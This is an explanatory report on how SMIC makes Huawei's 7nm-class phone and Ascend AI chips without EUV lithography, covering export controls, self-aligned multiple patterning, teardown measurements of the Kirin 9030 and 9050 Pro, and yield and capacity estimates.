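# Huawei's dependence on SMIC: advanced chips without EUV, their yields and the limits on tools

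## Why Huawei relies on SMIC, and how chips are made without EUV

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI processors, designs its own advanced chips but depends on other companies to manufacture them. Most of that work now goes to SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to its customers' designs. SMIC supplies Huawei with 7nm-class chips in volume without using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the printing technique that foundries elsewhere use for their densest chips. A larger share of SMIC's chips are faulty than at those foundries, and the good ones cost more to make and need more power for the same work.

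### How Huawei lost TSMC

Until 2020, Huawei's main chip manufacturer was Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, designed the Kirin processors for its phones, the Ascend accelerators for AI and the Kunpeng processors for servers, and TSMC made them on its newest production lines. Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first to use the next one, N5, according to the SemiAnalysis teardown *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026).

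Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) ranked Huawei as TSMC's second-largest customer. TSMC does not name its customers, but its *2019 Annual Report* puts the second-largest at under 10% of revenue in 2018 and 14% in 2019. Its *2020 Annual Report* lists a "Customer B" at the same 14% for 2019 and 12% for 2020. If Customer B is Huawei, as the ranking implies, its payments rose from about NT$153 billion in 2019 to NT$167 billion in 2020, although deliveries ended in mid-September that year. Buying ahead of the deadline would explain the increase.

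In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, so anyone sending them goods under US export jurisdiction needed a licence. Chips that TSMC made in Taiwan largely fell outside that jurisdiction, and TSMC kept delivering them for another year. On 15 May 2020 the department amended its foreign direct product rule, which brings some foreign goods under US control because they were made with American technology. Under the amended rule (Federal Register, 2020), a foundry outside the United States needed a licence to send Huawei a chip of Huawei's own design if essential production equipment, which included testing equipment, was itself the direct product of specified US technology or software.

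No leading foundry could avoid this by buying other machines. An analyst asked on TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), in July, whether the company would consider an advanced line with no American content. TSMC answered that this would make progress extremely difficult and that it was not working on one. It also confirmed that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and planned to ship it no wafers after 14 September, when the grace period for chips already in production ended. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* dates the end of shipments to 15 September.

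The May rule covered chips that Huawei had designed, but Huawei could still buy chips that others had designed and a foundry had made with the same American tools. The department closed this gap in August. Its final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), covers chips of anyone's design when Huawei is the buyer, a consignee or the end user, or when the chip goes into something that Huawei makes or orders. The bureau would presume against granting a licence, but would review case by case any item able to support telecoms equipment only below the 5G level. That exception fits Huawei's next step, which was to put Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones. Ahmad and Wagner recount that export controls limited it to the 4G versions.

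Huawei returned to its own chips in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on N+2, the second of its three 7nm-class processes (N+1, N+2 and N+3). The earlier Kirin 9000 was made on a more advanced process, TSMC's N5. The Kirin 9010 and 9020 were also made on N+2, and the Kirin 9030 followed on N+3. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) reports that by September 2025 SMIC was making all of Huawei's high-volume chips, both phone and AI processors. The 2020 rules cover transfers within a country as well as exports, so as written they also apply to a SMIC factory that uses American tools. SMIC itself has been on the Entity List since December 2020.

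The loss of efficiency is visible in Huawei's phones. Ahmad and Wagner compared the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 with Apple's low-power core and found that Apple's did 20% more integer work while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. They attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core designs. TSMC also makes Apple's chips on processes several generations newer than anything SMIC offers.

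### The stock of TSMC-made dies

Huawei has relied less completely on SMIC for AI processors than for phone chips. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a packaged AI chip may hold several. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two. While SMIC struggled to get production going, Huawei obtained Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of the export controls. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million of these dies.

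The TSMC stock alone could have covered Huawei's Ascend shipments for 2024 and 2025 with more than half a million dies to spare, before any losses in packaging. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Each 910C uses two dies and each of the others uses one, so Huawei would need between 0.5 and 0.8 million dies for 2024 and about 1.5 million for 2025. SMIC did make Ascend dies in that period, but Ascend shipments up to 2025 are poor evidence of how many.

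Epoch AI, a research group, cites a teardown of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A 910C is therefore not, by itself, proof of what SMIC can manufacture. However, a teardown of a handful of packages cannot establish TSMC's share of the silicon across a run of several hundred thousand.

Patel and colleagues expected the stock to last at most nine months from September 2025, and Epoch AI models it as used up in 2026, with the newer Ascend 950 depending much more heavily on SMIC. Huawei may still have some ways around SMIC after that. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets network switch chips and its server processor from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity free for Ascend. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, and Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment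 in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

### What one exposure can print

A foundry makes chips on a wafer, a silicon disc 300mm across. It builds transistors on the wafer, then the wires that join them, in dozens of patterned layers, and finally cuts the wafer into dies. By simple geometry, a wafer has room for about 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030 (around 140mm²) but only about 80 the size of those in the Ascend 910C (around 665mm²). Labels such as "7nm" name a node, or generation of manufacturing process, and don't measure any part of the chip. Lithographers have to deal with the pitch, which is the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next line in a repeating pattern.

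Lithography puts the pattern on each layer of a chip. A machine shines light through a mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, a developer washes part of the coating away, and an etch cuts the pattern into the material underneath. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193nm. They are called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5nm, and nobody has exported one to China.

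How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a formula that ASML, the Dutch company that makes both kinds of machine, gives for the smallest printable feature. For evenly spaced lines the smallest feature is half the pitch:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens can collect. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but water raises it to 1.35 in the best immersion machines. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, such as the angle of the illumination, the mask and the coating. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

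That limit comes from diffraction. A mask with parallel lines splits the light into beams, and the finer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens has to collect at least two of them, because one beam alone lights the wafer evenly and leaves no stripes. At the finest printable pitch, the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens. The pitch is then the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, so half the pitch is the wavelength divided by four times the numerical aperture.

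For DUV immersion, 193nm divided by 1.35 is about 143nm. At k1 = 0.25, the half-pitch is just under 36nm and the pitch about 71nm. No factory works at this limit, because the slightest blur would wipe out the lines. A more practical k1 of 0.28 gives a pitch of about 80nm, close to the 80–82nm of the Kirin 9030's middle wiring layers. Less regular patterns need more room, and *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019), a paper on printing the vertical connections between layers, uses a coarser resolution limit of 45nm for the same machines.

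For a standard EUV machine, with 13.5nm light and an aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a pitch of about 23nm at k1 = 0.28. In practice, random variation in EUV exposures keeps factories well above that figure. Even so, one EUV exposure can print lines so close together that a DUV machine can match them only by dividing its pitch afterwards.

### Dividing the pitch by two and by four

The usual way of dividing it is self-aligned double patterning, or SADP. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, describe the sequence up to the removal of the original lines, and a final etch completes it:

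1. Print a row of lines at a pitch that one exposure can manage. These lines are the mandrels, and they are temporary.
2. Coat everything with an even film, laid down one atomic layer at a time.
3. Etch straight downwards. This clears the film from the tops of the mandrels and from the floor between them, and leaves it standing on the sidewalls. The strips that remain are the spacers.
4. Dissolve the mandrels with a chemistry that does not attack the spacers.
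5. Etch the layer below, with the spacers as the mask.

Each mandrel leaves two spacers, one from each side, so the number of lines doubles and the pitch halves. The method is called "self-aligned" because the mandrel fixes the position of both spacers, so no second exposure has to be aligned between the lines of the first.

The lines come out evenly spaced only if the mandrels are the right width. If mandrels sit at an 80nm pitch and have spacers 20nm thick, the distance between the centres of a mandrel's two spacers is the mandrel's width plus 20nm. The distance across the open trench to the centre of the next spacer is the rest of the 80nm. A mandrel 20nm wide makes both distances 40nm. If the exposure leaves the mandrels 2nm too wide, the distances alternate between 42nm and 38nm over the whole wafer. Chipmakers call this pitchwalk. Measuring the average pitch will miss it, because the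 average is still 40nm.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning, or SAQP, runs the spacer cycle twice, using the lines from the first cycle to make the mandrels for the second. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density*, an article from the optics society SPIE, describes one such process for fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that form the body of a modern transistor. The engineers used DUV immersion to print 40nm lines with 50nm spaces, a pitch of 90nm, and transferred the pattern to a mandrel. They deposited silicon dioxide spacers, etched them with a fluorine plasma and removed the mandrel with an oxygen plasma. After an acid clean, they deposited and etched a second set of spacers and removed the second mandrel with chlorine. Then they etched the pattern through silicon nitride into the silicon. The final pitch was 22.5nm, a quarter of the original,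 from a single exposure. Average pitchwalk was 0.5nm, so good control is possible, at least in a development line.

Dividing the single-exposure figures by two and by four gives the floors for each method.

| Method | Smallest pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Smallest pitch at k1 = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| One DUV immersion exposure | 71nm | 80nm |
| SADP | 36nm | 40nm |
| SAQP | 18nm | 20nm |

Chen's *SAQP cost reduction*, a post on the industry site SemiWiki, gives nearly the same range, naming SAQP as the most likely technique in practice for pitches from 40nm down to 20nm. Pflüger and colleagues note that chipmakers outside China took SADP into volume production at the 14nm node and SAQP at the 10nm node. The tightest pitch that Ahmad and Wagner report for SMIC's N+3 process is 30–32nm, for the fins. That is well above the lowest pitch in the table, so optics alone would let SMIC go considerably further.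 But the limits in the table apply to bare parallel lines, and most of the expense comes from turning those lines into a working layer.

### What the extra steps cost

The American toolmaker Applied Materials, in *Advanced Patterning*, describes SAQP as one lithography step and two spacer depositions, but this count leaves out the cutting steps. A spacer runs all the way round its mandrel, including its ends, so removing the mandrel leaves a closed loop. Where the loops are to become wires, the factory has to cut them open, and Chen points out that the cutting steps need their own masks. A circuit also needs wires that stop and start at particular places along a line, which requires more cuts.

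These cuts are hard to print. With lines at a 32nm pitch, each line and each gap is about 16nm wide. A cut must sever its own line without touching either neighbour, so each edge of the cut has to fall inside a 16nm gap, with at most 8nm of room either way. Misplacement of the mask, errors in the size of the cut and pitchwalk in the lines must together stay within that 8nm. Cuts that sit too close together for one DUV exposure have to go on separate masks. Engineers can gain some tolerance by making neighbouring lines from different materials, so that etching one leaves the next intact even if the opening overlaps both. SemiWiki prefers this self-aligned method for its robustness, but it takes two masks because each material needs its own etch.

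Each added mask can also be misaligned, which the industry calls overlay error. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) examines SADP with a second, trimming mask. A shift of that mask does no harm where a spacer defines the edge of a feature, but where the mask itself defines the edge, the shift changes the feature's width and therefore the circuit's behaviour. Designers can avoid some of this by arranging the layout so that spacers define the critical edges, for instance by flipping a block of circuitry so that a mandrel lies along its border, but this leaves them fewer layouts to choose from.

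Each extra exposure also takes machine time, because the foundry has to coat, align, expose, develop, etch, clean and measure the wafer again. A lithography machine that exposes each layer three times finishes a third as many layers in a day, so a foundry with a fixed number of machines loses capacity with every cut mask it adds. The spacer steps take little lithography time but require more deposition and etching, so SMIC needs more of those tools for the same number of wafers. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* gives cost and production time as the reasons the industry tries to limit the number of patterning steps per layer.

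Losses from defects compound with each extra step. If each step ruined one die in 200, to use an invented figure, thirty steps would ruin about 14% of the dies. Real losses can be worse because the steps are not independent. Pflüger and colleagues studied a test wafer on which the first exposure deliberately varied from row to row. The error persisted through both spacer cycles and appeared in the final 32nm pattern as uneven spacing, known as pitchwalk. They add that when such lines serve as the mask for fins, small differences in spacing can turn into large differences in etch depth. Pitchwalk is also hard to detect. Their X-ray method measured it with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 2nm, which is as large as the errors a factory would want to find.

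Yield, the share of dies that work, is lower for large dies because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a fatal defect. This probably explains why Huawei has moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, for which Huawei could draw on TSMC silicon, has two logic dies of about 665mm² each, while the Ascend 950, which relies on SMIC, has two of about 400mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei likely shrank the dies to improve yield. Die size also helps to explain why, when Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025, SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend. Phone processors are much smaller, and they made better business sense.

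## What teardowns of Huawei's chips show

Huawei gives few technical details about its phone chips, and SMIC has published no roadmap that names its newest nodes. Most of what outsiders know about SMIC's advanced processes comes from laboratories that buy the products, take out the chips and measure them. The best known is TechInsights, which sells such analyses. SemiAnalysis now has a laboratory too, and chose the Kirin 9030 for its first public report.

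### How a laboratory measures a chip

The laboratory first strips off the packaging, photographs the bare die and marks out its blocks, such as processor cores, graphics and caches. Comparing the same block in two chip generations gives a first idea of how far the process has shrunk.

The laboratory measures the process by cutting slices thin enough for an electron beam to pass through and imaging them in a transmission electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner cut the Kirin 9030 in two directions, because the wires on each of the lower metal layers run at right angles to those on the next. A slice across the fins shows the wires of the even-numbered layers end-on, starting with the lowest layer, M0. A slice across the gates, which switch the transistors on and off, shows those of the odd-numbered layers.

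The slices are so small that it is easy to cut in the wrong place. While looking for logic in the graphics processor, Ahmad and Wagner found rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other, which looked like a very odd logic layout. X-ray analysis of the slice's elements showed that they had cut into a neighbouring block of memory. The measurements can also be off by several per cent. On their reference chip, which TSMC made on its N6 process, they measured one wiring layer at about 43nm instead of the expected 40nm, probably because the wires were sparse there.

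Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that analysts can see a finished chip's structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the tools that made it. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double patterning from quadruple patterning, but they do not assign any layer to EUV or DUV. The evidence that SMIC works without EUV therefore comes from the trade record, and the measured pitches are consistent with it.

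Teardowns can't measure yield either, because phones contain only dies that passed the factory's tests. A few phones also aren't enough to work out how many wafers SMIC runs each month. Counting the patterning steps gives some idea of the expense, but not a price per wafer.

### From a bitcoin miner to the Kirin 9000S

TechInsights found its first 7nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine from MinerVa. In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, it concluded that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology", now known as N+1. The most advanced SMIC node it had seen before was 14nm.

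A mining chip is an easy first product because it repeats one small circuit many times and needs very little memory. Making one does not prove that the process can make everything in a phone processor. TechInsights wrote only that the chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" with scaled logic and memory cells. Abt expected SMIC's production capability to be very limited.

The 7nm label was disputed from the start. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that the fins on SMIC's N+1 process were further apart than on TSMC's 10nm process, while the gate pitch and M2 wire pitch were the same. By those pitches alone, N+1 would be a 10nm process. But a foundry can also gain density by making its circuits shorter, with room for fewer wires, so the pitches do not settle the question. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western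 equipment* kept the 7nm label after a closer comparison and reported many similarities with TSMC's 7nm process. Its title overstates the evidence, because a teardown cannot show whose equipment made a chip. The text refers only to restrictions on the most advanced equipment.

Similar dimensions are weak evidence that SMIC copied TSMC's design, because two foundries that aim for the same density with the same type of DUV machine will end up with similar pitches. Some of the press still took the similarities as a sign of copying, as in TechPowerUp's *Chinese SMIC Ships 7 nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Design* (2022).

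The Kirin 9000S of 2023 was a much harder test, because a phone processor combines several kinds of processor core with graphics, an AI unit and large caches. In SMIC's N+2 process, which was used to make it, the gate pitch is 63nm and the tightest wires are about 40nm apart, going by the percentages Ahmad and Wagner give for the later shrink. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) can produce wires at that spacing, so N+2 did not need quadruple patterning for any of its wiring.

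The Kirin 9000, made on TSMC's N5 process, had two large AI cores and a small one. Huawei dropped one of the large cores in its chips made on SMIC's less advanced N+2 process, which Ahmad and Wagner put down to saving area.

### The Kirin 9030 and the N+3 process

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established in December 2025 that SMIC had made the Kirin 9030 on its N+3 process. Before anyone had opened the chip, observers had guessed that the process was 5nm, 6nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights shares its measurements only with subscribers, but Ahmad and Wagner published their own in June 2026. They compared the chip with MediaTek's Helio G99, a budget phone processor made on TSMC's N6, which is a later version of TSMC's 7nm process that uses EUV on some layers.

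The table gives the main dimensions. Cell height is the height of a standard cell, one of the small ready-made circuits that designers combine to build logic. The last column gives the method each N+3 pitch requires, given that SADP's minimum pitch is 36–40nm.

| | N+2 | N+3 | TSMC N6 | Patterning for N+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | not given | 30–32nm | 34nm | SAQP |
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm | SADP |
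| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm | – |
| M0 pitch | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm | SAQP |
| M1 pitch | 42nm | 38nm | 57nm | SADP |
| M2 pitch | 42nm | 40nm | 40nm | SADP |
| M3 pitch | 44nm | 44nm | 40nm | SADP |

Only the fins and the M0 wires are too fine for SADP. M1 is only just coarse enough, because its 38nm pitch requires SMIC to print the original lines at 76nm, close to the 71nm at which a DUV exposure fails altogether. The cross-sections support this reading. The line widths in M0 vary in the four-way pattern that two rounds of spacers leave, while M1 and M2 have the two-way split of a single round. The M0 trenches also narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute mainly to their tight pitch and depth.

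It was harder to work out how the fins were made. In the processor cores, the distance between neighbouring pairs of fins alternates between 78nm and 88nm, which could have come from an unusual mask with two different pitches. The fins in the memory block repeat in a more complex way. Ahmad and Wagner found that one regular grid would fit both patterns if SMIC printed lines at a 128nm pitch, divided that pitch by four and removed the fins it did not need.

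A piece of logic one gate pitch wide and one cell high covered 63 × 252 = 15,876 square nanometres on N+2 and covers 57 × 228 = 12,996 on N+3, which is 18% less. Die photographs show roughly similar reductions. Huawei's middle-sized processor core, whose design barely changed, shrank by about 22%, with better layout probably explaining the extra few points. Blocks of cache memory shrank by 18%, partly because N+2's memory cells had been unusually large. Huawei used the saved space to add a fourth middle core, go from four graphics units to six and enlarge the caches, while keeping the die nearly the same size.

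Ahmad and Wagner calculate transistor density from a weighted average of two standard cells, not a count of transistors across the chip. A simple logic gate gets 60% of the weight and a larger cell that stores one bit gets 40%. This gives 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) for N+3 and 107.7 for N6. The two processes have the same gate pitch, so SMIC's 5% lead comes entirely from its shorter cell, which is 228nm high compared with 240nm for N6. SMIC can make the cell shorter partly because it places the electrical contact for each gate directly above the transistor, while N6 puts it off to one side. The same formula gives about 93 MTr/mm² for N+2.

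### Whether N+3 is a 5nm process

TechInsights found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as "approaching 5nm-class". The later description is the one that spread, for instance in heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. The two statements are compatible, since a process can approach 5nm and still fall well short of it. In January 2026, TechInsights put "SMIC 7nm N+3" in the title of its floorplan report on the same chip.

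Ahmad and Wagner call N+3 a third-generation 7nm process, and on these figures that name fits better than a 5nm label. Its logic density is about 18% below that of TSMC's N5, which they put at around 138 MTr/mm². N+3 does have three M1 wires for every two gates, a ratio TSMC used throughout its N5 family, which is some support for the 5nm label. Ahmad and Wagner also estimate that its densest memory cell is about the size of Samsung's, but Samsung's 7nm and 5nm cells are themselves nearly the same size, so that comparison does little to distinguish the two classes.

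### Why tighter wires do not make a better process

The M0 wires on SMIC's N+3 process have a pitch of 32.5nm, tighter than the 36nm in Panther Lake, the first processor Intel has shipped on its far newer 18A process. However, 18A can go down to 32nm, and Intel chose the looser pitch because Panther Lake relies heavily on larger, faster cells.

M0 only connects transistors inside a cell, so its pitch is a poor guide to the whole process. Intel can also space its M0 wires more widely because 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer, leaving the front free for signals. SMIC's N+3 has to fit 55nm-wide power rails into the same layer as its finest wires. Although N+3 has the tighter M0 pitch, its logic is 38% less dense than 18A's densest cells. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* adds that 18A uses a newer type of transistor, whose gate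 wraps all the way around the channel.

Huawei's phones lag furthest in power consumption. Both the manufacturing process and the core's design contribute to the gap between Huawei's fastest core, which draws 4.5 watts, and Apple's 1-watt core. Comparing Huawei's core with an older Apple one helps separate the two causes. The fast core in Apple's M1, which TSMC made on N5 in 2020, also draws about 4.5 watts but is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mostly because of its design. It also runs at a clock speed about 16% higher for the same power, and the process matters more to that difference.

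The split is rough and probably understates the effect of the process. A core that does more work per cycle needs more transistors, and a denser process makes room for them. Ahmad and Wagner also found only one set of standard cells in the Kirin 9030, with two fins for each transistor. N6 offers a second set with three fins, which designers can use where speed matters more than area. A clean comparison would need the same core made by both foundries, which Ahmad and Wagner did not have.

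Moving to N+3 did not reliably save power either. Huawei's smallest core became 45% more efficient at integer work, but the middle core became 7% less efficient. Neither core could hold its rated top speed in testing.

### What could follow N+3

Ahmad and Wagner used the N+3 measurements to project what SMIC could still do without EUV. Their N+4 has a gate pitch of 54nm and a cell height of 198nm, for a density of 137.8 MTr/mm². The cell area would fall by another 18%, the same step as from N+2 to N+3, but SMIC would have to work harder for it:

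- Each cell would have room for four M0 wires between its power rails instead of five, which makes the circuits harder to connect.
- The gap between the two types of transistor in a cell would have to narrow.
- M2 would tighten to about 35nm, just past the theoretical limit of SADP, so SMIC would need SAQP for a layer that now needs only double patterning.
- M1 would tighten to 36nm and probably need SAQP too, unless SMIC relaxed it to one wire per gate and accepted less flexible wiring.

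They think each change is plausible alone, but that making all of them would take longer and cost more than the last step. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip on N+4 to be the Ascend 970, in late 2028.

N+5 would reach 163.6 MTr/mm², with a gate pitch of 53nm and a cell height of 170nm, matching the faster, less dense version of Intel's 18A. Most of the gain would come from moving the power wiring and some of the transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer, line up patterns on its back with transistors on its front, and build metal layers on the back. The wires on the front could then be spaced slightly further apart, though M0, at a pitch of about 34nm, would still need SAQP. Even if all this worked, SMIC would reach a density its rivals already have, but at a much higher cost.

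### LogicFolding and density per footprint

Huawei can also fit more transistors into a phone by stacking one die on top of another, using a method it calls LogicFolding. The two dies sit face to face, with their copper pads bonded directly together, and a single block of circuitry can spread over both. A signal that used to cross the die along a long wire can take a short vertical connection instead. Shorter wires need less power and fewer amplifying circuits, so the chip can run faster or at a lower voltage.

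The first mass-produced logic-folding chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, arrived in a folding phone on 7 September 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Huawei claims that density is 55% higher on the same node and that power is down by 66% in the AI unit, 58% in the graphics unit and 41% in the fast processor cores, according to Li's *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (2026).

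Two groups had looked inside the chip within a month. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes die photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights that show two dies of identical size, about 121mm² each. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open, and Bùi summarises the results in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The upper die does the computing and appears to be made on SMIC's N+3 node. The lower die holds cache and input-output circuits and appears to be made on the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the nodes. Around 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up about 8% of its usable area.

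The first version of LogicFolding folds less logic than its name implies. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes Huawei's lower die as mostly cache and input-output, and AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a separate bonded die. Huawei goes further than AMD by dividing individual blocks between the two dies. In the fastest core, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die, with their caches directly underneath.

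Huawei's density figures rose from 155 million transistors per mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million for the new two-layer chip. Huawei gets the second figure by counting the transistors in both layers and dividing by the area of one. Dividing by the area of all the silicon SMIC had to make gives 119 million, which is lower than the Kirin 9030 Pro's figure. The stack contains about 241mm² of silicon, compared with around 140mm² in the Kirin 9030. A foundry's density figure describes a single layer, because that density determines how many transistors come out of each wafer.

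Huawei's starting point of 155 MTr/mm² also comes from a formula that gives higher densities than the one behind N+3's 113.4. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's targets to their own scale and get 215 MTr/mm² for 2030 and 295 for 2031. An AMD accelerator with two stacked TSMC dies reaches 460 in 2026 when counted the same way, per unit of footprint. Two layers of today's logic could at most roughly double Huawei's single-layer density, so Ahmad and Wagner think the 2031 target implies a third layer, some use of EUV or a much denser underlying process.

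Stacking also multiplies the losses from faulty dies. Epoch AI calculates that if a phone die has a 70% yield and both dies in a stack must be good, only about half the stacks work, before counting bonding failures. This assumes the factory cannot test the dies and discard the bad ones first. There are only guesses about the Kirin 9050 Pro's yield. 凤凰网 suggests that its smaller dies should yield better than the Kirin 9030 Pro's, but that the finished stacks may yield poorly, because Huawei uses the chip only in the Pro Max and RS models of the Mate 90 series. Huawei might equally be reserving an expensive chip for its most expensive phones.

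## Estimates of yield and capacity, and why they disagree

SMIC does not publish yields or wafer volumes for its 7nm-class processes, so every figure in circulation is a leak, an inference or a model output. Estimates of capacity differ by a factor of two or more, and estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ by a factor of four. They also lead to different conclusions about whether Huawei is short of silicon or memory.

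### How yield falls with die size

The simplest yield model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random. A die of area A catches A × D of them on average, where D is the defect density, and the chance that it catches none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

Epoch AI starts from the Kirin 9020, a 137mm² phone processor made on N+2, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. At that yield, die area times defect density (A × D) is 0.357, so a die of 1.37cm² implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies that density to larger dies on a 300mm wafer.

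| Die | Area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Good dies | Two-die chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137mm² | 70% | 459 | 321 | – |
| Ascend 950 | 400mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 | 25 |
| Ascend 910C | 665mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 | 7 |
| Near the largest printable | 800mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 | 4 |

The output per wafer explains Huawei's move to smaller dies. One wafer gives 25 Ascend 950s instead of seven 910Cs. Each 950 has 40% less logic silicon than a 910C, but the total area of working silicon still doubles.

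These numbers are illustrative, because nobody outside SMIC and its customers knows the real defect density and the 70% is only an assumption. The effect of a small error in that assumption grows quickly with die size. The same formula would give a yield of 13% at 400mm² if half of the phone dies worked, and 62% if 85% of them did. The Ascend 950 is also made on N+3, which is newer than the Kirin 9020's process and may well have more defects.

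The model leaves out several factors that affect real yields. Huawei can sell some partly defective AI dies with the faulty cores switched off, which raises the usable share. Other dies have no defects but miss their speed or voltage targets, and some good dies are lost in packaging. Defects also tend to cluster on a few dies, leaving more of the others intact, so large dies usually yield somewhat better than the model predicts.

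### The yields that people report

The most specific press figure is for Cambricon, an AI chip designer that also uses SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies, made on N+2, are usable. Under the model, a die of about 620mm² would have a 20% yield. If Cambricon's dies are close to 850mm², roughly the largest a lithography machine can print, a 20% yield implies a lower defect density, at which about 77% of Kirin 9020 dies would work. Bloomberg's figure is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's assumption.

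A forecast of 30% yield for SMIC's "5nm" process is much weaker evidence. It was made before the process was in full production and comes from unnamed industry sources in a press report reposted on the SemiWiki forum, *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*. It also gives no die size. If the 30% was for phone dies, the yield on 400mm² dies would be about 3%. If it was for 400mm² dies, it would be close to the model's figure.

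Patel and colleagues call SMIC's yields on Ascend poor. They don't give a number in their text, but they calculate that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. If they mean a million a year, and each wafer holds 80 dies, roughly a fifth or more of the dies must work.

| Die | Process | Yield | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | N+2 | 70% | 2026 | Assumption by Epoch AI |
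| Cambricon's largest | N+2 | About 20% | Late 2025 | Bloomberg, via Tom's Hardware |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 7nm-class | About 20% or more | September 2025 | Implied by the figures of Patel and colleagues |
| Not specified | "5nm" | About 30% | Before full production | Unnamed sources, via SemiWiki |

### Whether N+3 can make AI chips

In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data centre AI chips, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would mean low yields on dies much larger than a phone processor. But Epoch AI gives N+3 as the process for the compute dies of both Huawei's Ascend 950 and its successor, the 960.

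Differences in die size explain much of the disagreement. At the model's defect density, an 800mm² die has a yield of 12%, which fits TechInsights' description, but Huawei chose dies half that size. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) conceded that smaller dies with advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

The two also apply different tests. TechInsights asked whether N+3 would succeed commercially and thought China might continue with it out of national pride even if it didn't. Huawei can't legally buy from TSMC, so it may accept a yield that would drive another customer to a different foundry. Around the start of 2026, the market research firm TrendForce still rated N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes, which suggests that the 950's dies cost Huawei more than their size alone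 would indicate.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC runs

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. Nikkei's sources gave a much lower figure in February 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). They said that all of China produced fewer than 20,000 wafers of such chips, presumably per month, and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. Some spoke of adding another 500,000 by 2030.

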